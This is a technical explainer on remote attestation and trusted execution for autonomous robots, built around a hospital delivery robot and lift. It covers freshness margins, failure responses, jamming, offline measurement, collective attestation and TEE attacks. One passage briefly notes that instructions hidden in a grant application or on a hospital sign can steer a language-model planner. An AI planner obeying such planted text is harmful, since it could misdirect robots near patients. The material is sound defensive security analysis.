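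Signing epoch markers prevents forgery, but an attacker on the network can still block or delay them. If the attacker blocks them from reaching one robot, all of its evidence looks stale. If the attacker delays them on their way to the lift, the lift may accept old evidence from a robot that malware has since infected.

### A deadline that depends on speed

A server can usually wait another second for a verifier, but an ambulance asking a traffic signal for a green light can't, because the answer is useless once the ambulance has passed the junction. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this deadline restricts attestation.

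They simulated the vehicle and the junction in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used real hardware for the security checks. A small microcontroller acted as the vehicle's on-board unit, and a Linux computer with a TPM acted as the roadside unit that controls the signal. When the vehicle requested priority, the roadside unit compared the on-board unit's address and firmware hash with a list. It then queried Keylime, an open-source attestation verifier, to check whether the roadside unit's own software was intact.

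The TPM evidence in this experiment therefore describes the roadside unit, not the vehicle. The vehicle's on-board unit had no protected hardware, so malware on it could have sent the expected hash. At the hospital, the equivalent would be a lift controller that proves its own state before it grants a robot's request. The arithmetic is the same if the robot supplies the ageing evidence.

Let *d* be the vehicle's distance from the junction and *v* its speed, so that it has *D* = *d*/*v* seconds left. The request is made at time *t*ᵣ, the decision at *t*_d, and the evidence behind the decision dates from *t*ₐ. *F* is the greatest age that the policy allows. Nikou and colleagues define two margins:

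- response margin = *D* − (*t*_d − *t*ᵣ)
- freshness margin = *F* − (*t*_d − *t*ₐ)

They replace the usual yes or no with four outcomes:

- Permit, if the evidence shows intact software and neither margin is negative.
- Deny for integrity, if the evidence shows a problem with the software.
- Deny as stale, if the software looked intact but the evidence is too old.
- Deny as late, if the evidence is good and recent but the decision took too long.

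A vehicle 50 metres away and travelling at 80 km/h has 2.25 seconds left. Suppose that *F* is also 2.25 seconds, the evidence is 1.5 seconds old when the vehicle makes its request, and the decision takes half a second. The evidence is then 2 seconds old at the decision, and the request is permitted. If the evidence had been 2 seconds old at the request, it would have been 2.5 seconds old at the decision, and the request would have been denied as stale. A gate that checked only the last verdict would permit both requests.

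### How a late decision can look like old evidence

The experiment set *F* equal to *D*, so the evidence could never be older than the time the vehicle had left. This choice has an awkward consequence. If the roadside unit collects evidence at regular intervals, the evidence behind a decision always predates the request. The evidence is therefore at least as old as the decision is slow:

*t*_d − *t*ₐ ≥ *t*_d − *t*ᵣ > *D* ≥ *F*

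Every late decision then fails the freshness test too, and because the system checks staleness first, it never reports "late". Nikou and colleagues call this masking. An engineer who saw only "stale" might collect evidence more often when the fault was a slow network. The system can report late decisions if *F* is longer than *D*, or if the machine gathers new evidence after each request, since that evidence can be recent even when the decision is slow.

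### The minimum distance

When *F* = *D*, the freshness test decides the outcome. Let *T* be the interval between checks and φ the fraction of that interval that has passed when the request arrives, from 0 just after a check to 1 just before the next. The evidence is φ*T* seconds old at the request and ages by a further *L* seconds while the system decides. The request succeeds if

φ*T* + *L* ≤ *d*/*v*

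which rearranges to

minimum distance = *v* × (*L* + φ*T*)

In 50 trials, the median decision time was 420 milliseconds, and 95% of decisions took no more than 559. Using 0.559 seconds for *L* gives the distances below. The last column applies the same formula to the hospital's delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second, but only as an illustration, because the delay comes from the traffic experiment.

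| Age of evidence at the request | Vehicle at 50 km/h | Vehicle at 110 km/h | Delivery robot at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 7.8 m | 17.1 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 seconds (worst case, checks every 2 s) | 35.5 m | 78.2 m | 3.8 m |
| 10 seconds (worst case, checks every 10 s) | 146.7 m | 322.6 m | 15.8 m |

Nikou and colleagues also tested 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, counting a combination as feasible if at least 95% of the measured delays would have met both limits. With a check every 2 seconds, 46 of the 60 were feasible. With a check every 10 seconds, the longest gap their verifier tolerated, only 24 were. Keeping the 2-second interval but making every decision five times slower left 27 feasible. The interval therefore mattered about as much as a large change in network and hardware speed, and an operator can change the interval in a settings file.

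The verifier ran on the same computer it was checking. An attacker who had taken over the roadside unit could have ignored a bad verdict, so the experiment shows only that the system detects changed files. Fifty samples are too few to guarantee a 95% success rate. The vehicle moved at constant speed in a simulator, and messages travelled over an ordinary network rather than a vehicle radio. The ages of the evidence came from the configured interval, because Keylime recorded times only to the nearest second. No decision was late, since the slowest took 624 milliseconds and the shortest deadline was 655. The distances are also optimistic, because a real signal needs time to change and clear the junction before the vehicle arrives.

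### What the formula means for a robot that can wait

The delivery robot needs the answer before it has to start braking for the door. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier speed-limit example, it takes 1.2 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. Adding that distance raises the figures in the last column to about 5 metres for a 2-second interval and 17 metres for a 10-second one.

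The rule *F* = *D* doesn't suit the lift well, however. Under the passport model, a robot may carry an hour-old result, and the formula would then require it to call the lift from more than 5 kilometres away. An ambulance loses its right of way if the answer is late, but a delivery robot only has to wait a few seconds, so its evidence doesn't need to be younger than its travel time.

A better age limit would depend on how quickly each fact can change and how much harm the change could do. Firmware that can change only at a restart could have a limit of several hours, provided the robot also proves that it hasn't restarted. A speed limit that software can change at any moment might have an age limit of one minute, and the control mode a few seconds. RFC 9334 makes this policy possible by allowing a separate timestamp for each claim. If the robot refreshed its speed evidence every 10 seconds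 under a one-minute limit, the evidence would normally still be valid at the lift. The robot could then call the lift from 2 metres away without slowing down, allowing 0.8 metres for the decision and 1.2 metres for braking. However, an attacker who raised the speed limit might have up to a minute before the lift detected the change.

Some robots do face a hard deadline. A pavement robot that asks a pedestrian crossing to hold traffic cannot safely stop halfway to wait for a verifier, so it should get the verifier's answer before leaving the kerb, and that answer should stay valid until the robot reaches the other side.

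### When a check fails

In a data centre, the usual response to a failed check is to cut the machine off, and its work can move to another server. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a system in which Keylime detected a violation in under a second and the other servers had dropped their connections to the suspect machine after about three seconds. If a delivery robot loses its network connection in a corridor, the heavy machine is still in the way and nobody can direct it.

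Many failed checks are also false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail Keylime's checks. A robot should therefore not stop for every failed check.

The mildest response is to refuse the robot only new privileges. The lift stays shut, but the robot may finish a delivery on its current floor. This is the right default for stale or missing evidence, and the lift company can enforce it without the robot's cooperation. However, this response doesn't protect patients from a compromised robot that is already on a children's ward.

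Reducing the robot's powers addresses that problem. The robot might slow to 0.3 metres per second, lock its medicine drawer and refuse remote driving. The part that failed the check must not enforce these limits, so the safety controller should do it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by a language model, rejects ordinary actions if a signature is invalid, a mission has expired or the checking program has crashed. It can still allow a few emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position or calling for help. These actions have their own narrow policy, so they remain available if the main check fails.

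A robot with spare parts may be able to continue without the suspect one. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (2026) works through a case in which an attacker has compromised a camera needed both to carry a cube and to avoid collisions. The system isolates that camera and uses another onboard camera instead. *RobResilience* (2026) tests possible remedies of this kind and halts the task if none is feasible. On the delivery robot, any replacement for the scanner would have to cover the same area, since a rear-facing camera can't detect people in front.

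Whether stopping is the safest response depends on where the robot is. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024) warns that some systems have no command that is safe in every state, and that doing nothing can be dangerous. A robot that stops in a fire exit or lift doorway is a hazard, and so is an arm that lets go of a heavy load. The robot's maker should therefore define safe stopping places and make a short, slow drive to the nearest one part of the stopping procedure.

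The table shows how a hospital could combine these responses.

| What happened | Lift or door | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| The safety controller, brakes or scanners failed the integrity check | Refuse and alert staff | Stop at the nearest safe place and wait for a technician |
| Another part failed the integrity check | Refuse and alert staff | Return to base at a speed that the safety controller limits |
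| The evidence is stale | Ask for new evidence | Collect it and wait |
| The decision was late | Tell the robot to ask again | Wait, and ask earlier next time |
| No answer arrived | Refuse, but let staff authorise one ride | Keep existing powers for a limited time |

News of a failed check may also arrive while the robot is in the lift. The lift should then finish the ride, since stopping between floors could trap a passenger with the robot. The lift can open its doors at the next floor and refuse the robot's next call.

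None of these responses should affect the robot's ability to avoid people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying how each unavailable or untrusted dependency affects what a robot may do, and keeping collision avoidance available when communication fails. If the robot's obstacle detection ran on a remote server, losing the connection would disable it along with attestation.

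### Jamming

An attacker who cannot forge evidence can still stop it from arriving. Nikou and colleagues flooded their network with about 17,000 messages a second, and the average decision slowed from 423 to 539 milliseconds. They did not attempt a real attack. They also ran only seven trials under load, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the slowest decision under load took 656 milliseconds, just over the shortest deadline in the experiment.

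False data can have the same effect as a radio jammer. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) considers an attacker who gets a malicious ROS 2 package onto a robot with only ordinary permissions. The package can publish abnormal camera images or joint readings that lead the verifier to reject good work, repeat diagnostics or halt the job.

If every robot stops when its evidence fails to arrive, someone with a jammer can halt all the hospital's deliveries. But if missing evidence counts as a pass, a compromised robot can avoid detection by sending none. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot's powers expire in stages. For example, it could work normally on its current floor for 10 minutes, then finish its delivery at reduced speed, and after an hour park and wait for a person. The robot then never gains a new power by withholding evidence, and a short interruption barely disrupts deliveries.

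An attacker can also target the fallback. Some satellites accept an unencrypted command that puts them into a less protected safe mode, so that operators can recover them when they no longer accept encrypted commands. According to *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (2026), an attacker who learns this command can force the change and exploit the weaker protection. In the hospital, a nurse's badge can open a door when the verifier is unreachable, so an attacker could jam the Wi-Fi and wait for a busy nurse to badge a doctored robot through. The override should therefore cover one robot and one door, leave a record, and keep the robot at reduced speed until it passes a check.

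The hospital can often distinguish jamming from a faulty robot by comparing the robots. If one robot doesn't answer but three others on the same floor do, the problem is probably in that robot. If all four stop answering at once, the cause is more likely the network or a jammer.

### Records from robots out of contact

A robot that has been offline for three hours could pass a check when it reconnects, even if malware controlled it for two of those hours and then deleted itself. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) addresses this by having the device measure itself on a schedule and store the results.

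At each scheduled time *t*, a protected routine hashes the device's memory and stores the record

*M*ₜ = (*t*, H(memory), MAC(*K*, *t*, H(memory)))

where MAC is a keyed hash, such as HMAC, and *K* is the secret key. Malware cannot read *K*, so it can delete or damage records but not forge them. The records can therefore sit in ordinary memory, and a missing one counts as evidence against the device.

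The time between measurements, *T*_M, limits how long malware can hide, and the time between collections, *T*_C, limits how long the verifier may take to find out. If the device has room for *n* records and overwrites the oldest, the verifier has to collect them at least once every *n* × *T*_M. If the delivery robot measures itself every 10 minutes and may be out of contact for up to 8 hours, it needs room for 48 records. At about 72 bytes each, they take up less than 4 kilobytes.

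Malware that stays for 3 minutes at a random time has a 30% chance of being present during one of these measurements. If the attacker knows the schedule, the malware can arrive just after one measurement and leave before the next. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, which the device generates from its secret key. Malware must also be unable to change the clock, because it might otherwise turn the clock back and replace a bad record with a clean one for the same time.

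On a 1 GHz board, collecting a stored record took 0.015 milliseconds, while making a new measurement of 10 megabytes took 285.6 milliseconds. Using stored records makes the exchange at the lift much quicker, but each measurement still takes just as long. An 8 MHz chip needed 7 seconds to measure 10 kilobytes, which a motor drive cannot spare while the robot is moving. ERASMUS lets the device postpone a measurement within a set window. Malware could postpone every measurement, so the verifier needs a rule about how many postponements to accept. The robot's own log of when it was parked would help, provided it came from the safety controller.

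The stored records also don't stop malware while it is acting. If the robot raised its own speed limit in the basement at 09:00 and reconnected at noon, the hospital would learn of it three hours late. So a lift should request the robot's full history as well as its latest state, and the on-board speed limiter has to work without a connection.

*A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) describes a way to order offline evidence without relying only on a clock. The method was designed to show how somebody wrote a document. The verifier sends a nonce before the connection drops, and the protected software computes each later checkpoint from the previous one with a deliberately slow function. Each step also mixes in the writer's unpredictable behaviour, so an attacker cannot prepare an hour of checkpoints in advance. A robot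 would need an equally unpredictable input, perhaps camera noise, and the slow function would use battery power throughout the shift.

### Attestation while joining a network

A robot that returns to the network has to authenticate anyway, so it can attest in the same exchange. EDHOC (Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman Over COSE) is a compact protocol in which two devices authenticate each other and agree on session keys in three short messages. Song, Fedrecheski and colleagues (2025), in *AuRA*, put attestation into optional fields of those messages:

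1. The robot lists the kinds of evidence that it can produce.
2. The network replies with its choice and a nonce from the verifier.
3. The robot returns its signed evidence, encrypted with the rest of the message.

They tested this on the DotBot, a small research robot with a 64 MHz processor. The three messages took 42, 59 and 223 bytes, of which attestation accounted for 4, 13 and 202. The largest fits in one Bluetooth Low Energy packet, which holds up to 255 bytes. An ML-DSA-65 signature alone would need 13 such packets, so switching to quantum-safe signatures would remove much of the advantage.

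The whole exchange took 5.51 seconds, mostly for cryptography. Signing the evidence took about 2 seconds, and hashing and encoding 520 kilobytes of firmware took 1.53. Song, Vucinic and Watteyne had earlier measured 728 milliseconds to hash the same amount on the same type of chip and 780 on an older one (*Standards-based Remote Attestation for Internet-of-Things Swarms*, 2024). The 1.53-second figure includes encoding, so it is not directly comparable. Song, Fedrecheski and colleagues ran the cryptography in software and estimate that dedicated hardware could make these operations up to twice as fast.

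A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers more than 8 metres during the 5.51-second exchange. It should therefore run the exchange when it joins the network, not at each door, and use the resulting session keys afterwards. Those keys prove that the same robot is still communicating, but the evidence behind them ages, so the robot has to repeat the exchange at intervals.

The method also does not specify how the device protects its measuring code, so a small controller still needs a root of trust such as DICE.

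*Remote attestation over EDHOC* (Song and Selander, 2026), a draft IETF standard, adds protection against relayed evidence. It requires the robot's signature to cover a value derived from the opening messages and the robot's identity, so an attacker cannot reuse evidence from another session. Like the paired certificates in RFC 9683, this stops a doctored robot from passing off a clean robot's evidence as its own, but not from relaying the whole conversation. The draft also supports the passport model and requires stored results to carry a timestamp or an expiry time.

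### Robots that check each other

When a robot cannot reach the verifier, another robot may be able to help. *Optimizing Age of Trust and Throughput in Multi-Hop UAV-Aided IoT Networks* (2025) proposes sending a drone to attest remote devices and planning its route partly by how long ago each device last passed a check. Similarly, a hospital robot could collect signed records from another robot stuck in the basement and deliver them upstairs.

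Collective attestation checks a whole group of devices in one operation. In SEDA, the first such protocol, the devices form a tree. Each device checks the ones below it and passes a count of healthy devices up the tree, so that the verifier receives a total for the whole group. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 such protocols and finds large differences in what they protect against.

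Some protocols depend on keys that every device shares. In SIMPLE+, for example, all the devices and the verifier hold the same two keys. An attacker who opens one robot and extracts them can impersonate the entire group. Giving each robot its own key limits the damage to that robot.

Malware can also move between robots during a check. Suppose a verifier checks six robots one after another between 14:00 and 14:05, and malware starts on robot 6. After robot 1 has passed at 14:01, the malware copies itself there and deletes itself from robot 6 before that robot's check at 14:04. All six pass, although the six were never all clean at the same time. Measuring every robot at the same instant would catch this, but it requires closely synchronised clocks or special hardware. Almost all the protocols that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed check devices at different times.

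To detect physical tampering, some protocols have devices send each other regular signals, called heartbeats. These protocols assume an attacker needs to take a device offline for some minimum time to extract its keys. If that time is 10 minutes, a robot that has been silent for longer becomes suspect. But a delivery robot may spend 12 minutes in a hospital basement without a signal, and an attacker with a jammer could make every robot look stolen. The hospital would need to inspect or re-enrol each one, so heartbeats suit a warehouse with good coverage better than a hospital with many dead spots.

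As with VRASED, an attacker can tie up small devices by sending them attestation requests. Devices should authenticate each request and reject repeated ones, or measure themselves on their own schedule as in ERASMUS.

Many of the protocols guarantee only that a device reported as healthy was healthy at some point during the check. A device reported as unhealthy may just have failed to answer. Ahmadi and colleagues confirmed this asymmetry for SIMPLE+ with an automated proof tool, in a model with two devices and up to two rounds. Most of the other protocols rest on informal arguments. A protocol for robots should distinguish a device that didn't answer from one that failed its measurement.

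Movement also causes difficulty because protocols such as SEDA need the connections between devices to stay almost unchanged during the check. Carpent and colleagues suggest combining stored self-measurements with a protocol that only collects reports. Robots would then need to stay in contact only long enough to pass on a few records.

*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu et al., 2026) addresses the gap between a successful check and the moment the owner connects to the device. The devices agree on a session key during the group check. Each device's TPM releases a secret needed for that key only if its registers hold the expected values, so a device that has loaded the wrong software cannot complete the connection. The owner also stays in control when a cloud service relays the checks, which would matter to a hospital whose robot maker runs the fleet server. An attack after the session starts would still go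 unnoticed until the next check.

For most robot fleets, combining the robots' evidence into one answer saves little bandwidth. If 500 warehouse robots each sent a 223-byte message like AuRA's, the total would be about 112 kilobytes, which an ordinary Wi-Fi network can carry easily. A single answer would also hide which robot to stop. It is more useful for robots to pass on each other's signed evidence unchanged and leave the judgement to a verifier elsewhere, because a compromised carrier can then lose or delay the evidence but cannot turn a bad result into a good one.

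## Protected execution from confidential computing, on a machine strangers can touch

ARI's flight recorder and ERASMUS's stored measurements each depend on a small piece of code that malware cannot reach. Confidential computing gives much larger programs the same protection by running them in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the machine owner's software cannot read or alter.

Confidential computing is used mainly in the cloud, where companies rent out virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can ordinarily read and change everything in their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's design prevents this. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to swap, replay or move the encrypted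 data. It also signs a report of what it loaded, so a customer can check the virtual machine remotely.

| Technology | What it protects | Where it runs | Possible use for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program, called an enclave | Servers | Small cloud services |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Cloud servers | A cloud service that plans for the robot |
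| NVIDIA confidential mode | Work on a graphics processor (GPU) | Data-centre GPUs | The planning service's model |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, called a realm | No production hardware yet | The robot's autonomy computer, in future |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the ordinary system | Phones and embedded chips | Signing keys and monitors on the robot |

Arm CCA would be the natural choice for robots with Arm processors, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) tested it on an emulator because no production hardware was available. For now, a robot is more likely to contain TrustZone and to connect to cloud servers that use the server technologies.

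### Measuring a virtual machine at launch

Suppose a company runs a planning service for the hospital's robots on a rented AMD server. A robot sends camera images and an instruction, and the service returns a route. The robot needs to verify what software produced the route before following it.

The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, measures the virtual machine as it starts. For each page of initial memory, it calculates

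new hash = H(old hash ‖ H(page contents) ‖ address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

As with a TPM register, changing any page or the loading order changes the final launch hash. The hash usually covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's startup options and the processor's starting state, but nothing loaded later. If the service reads its planning model from disk after starting, the launch hash does not identify that model, so the measured software has to hash the model and add the result to the report.

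### One report, field by field

A SEV-SNP report is about a kilobyte long. These are the fields that matter most to the robot.

| Field | Contents | What the robot should check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The launch hash | It belongs to an accepted release of the service |
| Policy | Rules fixed at launch | Debugging is off |
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by the virtual machine | They match the robot's nonce, the service's connection key and the model's hash |
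| Privilege level | The layer inside the virtual machine that asked for the report | It is the expected layer |
| Reported firmware version | The version that determined the signing key | It is not older than the robot's minimum |
| Platform information | The server's state, such as whether a startup memory check finished | The required protections are on |
| Mitigation lists | Security fixes active at launch and now | The required fixes are present |
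| Chip ID | A number unique to the processor | It belongs to a known machine |
| Signer's key | A hash of the key that authorised the launch, if any | It belongs to the service's developer |
| Signature | An elliptic-curve signature over the rest | It leads back to AMD |

The report data field has room for only one hash. If *N* is the robot's nonce, *pk* the service's public connection key and *m* the hash of its model, the service can fill the field with H(*N* ‖ *pk* ‖ *m*) and send *pk* and *m* separately. Without *pk* in the hash, an attacker in the middle could forward a genuine report over a connection that ends on the attacker's own computer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this binding as making the attestation apply to the channel in use.

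The signer's key field makes updates easier. The developer can sign the expected launch hash in advance, and the Secure Processor will then not start a virtual machine with any other hash. A robot could store the developer's key instead of the hash of every release, and reject old releases by checking the security version number, which is also in the report.

To check the signature, the robot follows a chain of three AMD keys. A root key signs a key for each processor family, which signs a certificate for the individual chip. The chip's key depends on secrets fused into it during manufacture and on its firmware version, so a firmware update produces a new key. The robot should carry its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one. It also needs AMD's list of revoked certificates, which it can refresh while charging.

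The chain of trust depends on the chip's secrets staying secret. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone. They could then forge reports with any firmware version, so requiring a minimum version would not have stopped them. Because each processor family has its own certificate, a robot could refuse that whole generation.

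### Releasing a model only to a genuine robot

RFC 9334 describes a manufacturer that wants to keep a learned model secret, possibly even from the device's buyer. For the delivery robot, the exchange could work as follows.

1. The maker encrypts the model's weights with a key *K* and sends the encrypted file with an ordinary update.
2. The robot's protected environment creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and asks the maker's server for a nonce *N*.
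3. It obtains a signed report that contains H(*pk* ‖ *N*), where *pk* is its public key.
4. The server checks the signature, the measurement, the debug state and the nonce.
5. If everything passes, the server encrypts *K* with *pk* and sends it back.

Malware in the robot's ordinary operating system can copy every message and the encrypted file, but it can't recover *K* without the private key. This protects the maker's investment but doesn't directly benefit the lift company. The maker can also withhold *K* from a robot that runs an outdated release, which could enforce a safety fix or force a hospital to buy a new robot.

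A robot that restarts without a network connection, such as in a basement, cannot request *K*. The protected environment could store a copy that only the same software on the same chip can decrypt, but then the maker can no longer withdraw the key. An expiry date would be a compromise, as long as the owner cannot turn back the robot's clock.

The weights also have to be decrypted wherever the model runs, usually on the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that NVIDIA's confidential mode works only together with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. On a robot without both, key release protects the weights in storage and in transit, but someone with administrator rights may be able to copy them from memory once the model starts.

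### Checking a cloud planner before obeying it

When the planning service runs in the cloud, the robot is the relying party. It can refuse routes from a service whose report fails verification, and fall back on its own simpler planner at reduced speed. The robot only needs to check the report once, when the connection opens, to tie later messages to the measured software, though an attacker could still exploit a bug in that software afterwards.

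The main processor's report does not cover the GPU that runs the model. The GPU signs its own report with a key derived from an identity burnt into the chip, and uses SPDM to agree on encryption keys with the virtual machine. The robot can check both reports, or it can rely on the measured service to check the GPU. Either way, the robot depends on software that outsiders can barely inspect. Much of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues had to infer what its parts do by intercepting messages and comparing them with patents. Their test server also couldn't run confidential mode across several GPUs, which a large planning model might need.

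Attestation at connection time leaves a narrower problem, which is whether the service used the robot's actual images. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a solution for a quite different setting, in which a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. The protected environment signs a record that links hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules to the result. For the robot, the equivalent would be

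β = Sign(*sk*, H(*x*) ‖ *m* ‖ *t* ‖ *p*)

where *sk* is the service's private key, *x* the images and instruction, *m* the hash of the model and its standing instructions, *t* the time and *p* the route. Suppose a faulty or malicious program between the robot and the model drops the image that shows a child in the corridor. The robot still has the original images, so it finds that H(*x*) is wrong and rejects the route.

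Bicakci says explicitly that such a record does not certify a good decision. An applicant can hide instructions to the model in a grant application, and somebody could tape up a sign in a hospital with instructions for the planner to send robots elsewhere. The signature on the resulting route would still be valid, so the robot needs its own speed limiter and obstacle detection, however good the service's report is.

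The benefit to patients is clearer. The robot's cameras film them all day, and a protected service can plan from the footage without revealing it to the cloud company.

### Keeping a key or a monitor away from the operating system

TrustZone divides one processor into a normal world, which runs the ordinary system, and a secure world, which the normal world cannot read. *Privaros* (2020) describes delivery drones that run ROS in the normal world and keep each drone's private key and attestation code in the secure world. A site that receives a drone can check that the drone is running the programs that enforce the site's privacy rules.

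Malware in the normal world can't copy the key, but it may be able to get the secure world to sign something false. The secure world should therefore sign only measurements it took itself.

*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) proposes running a monitor for ROS messages inside a TEE, because ROS 2's own security features do not stop an attacker with privileged access. Such an attacker can still keep messages from reaching the monitor, so the monitor should treat missing messages as a fault.

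*Janus* (Longari, Jannone and colleagues, 2024) is a monitor for industrial arms that avoids this dependence by reading the sensors directly. These arms usually have two controllers. A high-level controller works out where each joint should be, and a low-level controller adjusts the motors many times a second to get it there. Janus watches for attacks on the low-level controller and runs on the same microcontroller.

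Its test is physical. From the arm's mass, shape and speed, Janus calculates how much turning force, or torque, the motors should produce, and tracks the part it cannot explain. If *u* is the unexplained torque, the warning signal *r* changes at the rate

d*r*/d*t* = *k*(*u* − *r*)

where *k* is a constant. If an attack suddenly adds a steady torque *u*, then *r* = *u*(1 − e^(−*kt*)), so the signal climbs towards *u* and raises the alarm when it passes a threshold. A larger *k* gives a faster response.

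1. The controller starts in the secure world, sets a timer and switches to the normal world, which moves the arm.
2. When the timer fires, the secure world takes over, whatever the normal world is doing.
3. It reads the position and current sensors, updates *r* and compares it with the threshold.
4. If *r* is too high, it stops the motors, and the arm needs a restart. Otherwise the normal world continues.

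Longari and colleagues simulated an arm with two joints and two links, each a metre long and weighing 50 kilograms. They ran 14 attacks on four 10-second movements and tried three versions of the warning signal.

| Attack | Time to detection | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed false offset in the position readings | 0.01 to 0.07 s | 2.3 mm |
| Motor torque stuck at a constant value | 0.09 to 0.39 s | 52 mm |
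| Position readings that drift steadily | Often never | 281 mm |

A steady drift defeats Janus because it produces only a small, constant warning signal while the position error keeps growing. Adding up the signal over the whole movement caught some drifts that the plain version missed, but no version detected a drift when the arm moved in a straight line. Longari and colleagues argue that such slow attacks threaten product quality more than people. That is hard to accept when the arm can end up 28 centimetres from its path within 10 seconds, perhaps where a pharmacist is standing. An independent camera, as in ViSTR-GP, would cover this weakness.

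The runs without an attack produced no false alarms, but the researchers had set the thresholds so that friction and modelling errors would not trigger any in those same movements. Data from a real six-motor arm were more encouraging, because the warning signal in normal work stayed about a thousand times below the thresholds, though nobody attacked that arm.

On a development board with TrustZone, each check took 1.408 milliseconds, including 0.012 milliseconds to switch between the normal and secure worlds. The whole check takes up 14% of a 10-millisecond control cycle. A controller with a 1-millisecond cycle would need a faster chip, because the check alone would take longer than the cycle.

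Janus also trusts the sensors and the high-level controller, so an attacker who changes the arm's task gets past it. It also acts locally, without reporting to anyone. The secure world could provide attestation by signing the number of alarms and the highest value of *r* since the last check. This would give an outside party evidence about the arm's movement, produced by code that the main software cannot alter.

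### Who needs protection from whom

Cloud confidential computing protects a program from the operator of the machine it runs on, but the lift company wants protection from what the program does. A planner inside a protected virtual machine can still drive the robot into a patient. Encrypting the planner's memory can also increase the risk, because the hospital's security staff cannot inspect it for malware that got in through a bug.

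The lift company can still benefit from the isolation. If the speed limiter runs in the secure world and controls the only path to the motors, the company no longer has to trust the Linux kernel when the robot reports its limit.

SEV-SNP also does not guarantee availability, so the hypervisor can pause a protected virtual machine or delay the signals that reach it. When a server pauses, its customer loses time or money, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres without steering if its motion controller pauses for half a second. Stopping functions therefore don't belong in a virtual machine that other software schedules. Janus avoids this problem because its secure-world timer takes priority over the normal world.

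Server designs also treat everything outside the processor chip as untrusted, including memory, disks and network cards. Encryption solves most of this problem for a cloud program, which can encrypt a file before it leaves the chip. A robot's program can't encrypt a wheel command if the motor drive expects plain numbers, and it has no way to confirm that a camera's image is genuine.

Device assignment extends the protected area to a device. In AMD's SEV-TIO and Intel's TDX Connect, the virtual machine checks the device's identity and evidence before giving it direct access to protected memory. Both are built around PCIe, the fast connection that servers use for graphics and network cards. A robot's GPU might join a protected area this way, but wheel drives on a CAN bus and cameras on USB could not. Extending protection to devices is easier on small microcontrollers, because TrustZone can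 reserve a sensor connection for the secure world, as Janus does.

A protected connection, like a signed position, carries whatever the sensor reports, even if it is false. *Seeing is Not Believing* makes the same point about ROS 2's message security.

### Attackers who can reach the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory. Intel acknowledges that both can expose the keys that sign SGX's attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for software that isn't running in an enclave.

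TEE.fail works against the newest protections, including TDX and SEV-SNP. The researchers told SecurityWeek that it also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation depends on a protected virtual machine. According to a description quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack is cheap and simple and takes three minutes. The attacker must also have compromised the server's operating system kernel.

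The chip makers responded that they do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, for the first two, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. AMD has made exceptions, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for another attack that needs physical access, although the company considers that one out of scope too.

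This position is defensible for a data centre. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential cloud products as collaborations between a hardware vendor and a cloud operator. The chip keeps out hostile software, and the operator's guards and locked doors keep out people. Customers don't trust the cloud company's control of the hypervisor, but they do trust the company to secure the building.

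A robot in a corridor has only the chip's half of that arrangement. A visitor may get a few minutes alone with it, a thief can take it home, and a dishonest owner can work on it every night. The three attacks show that a valid report can come from a machine whose owner has defeated its protection, and that the manufacturer may regard this as the customer's problem. None of them targeted a robot's computer, so they do not show that TrustZone or a particular robot is broken.

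The cloud planner is easier to defend. Sakurai considers an attacker who owns a genuine server, breaks its protection, and passes it off as a machine in a guarded data centre. To prevent this, Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the data centre sign a certificate for each processor's unique ID. The robot compares that ID with the one in the attestation report and rejects a server that isn't on the organisation's list. This added about 5 milliseconds to verification. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses TPMs to show that a machine is in a known data centre, and Sakurai cites a time of 300 to 550 milliseconds for each TPM quote. Both methods are fast enough for a check the robot makes only when it connects.

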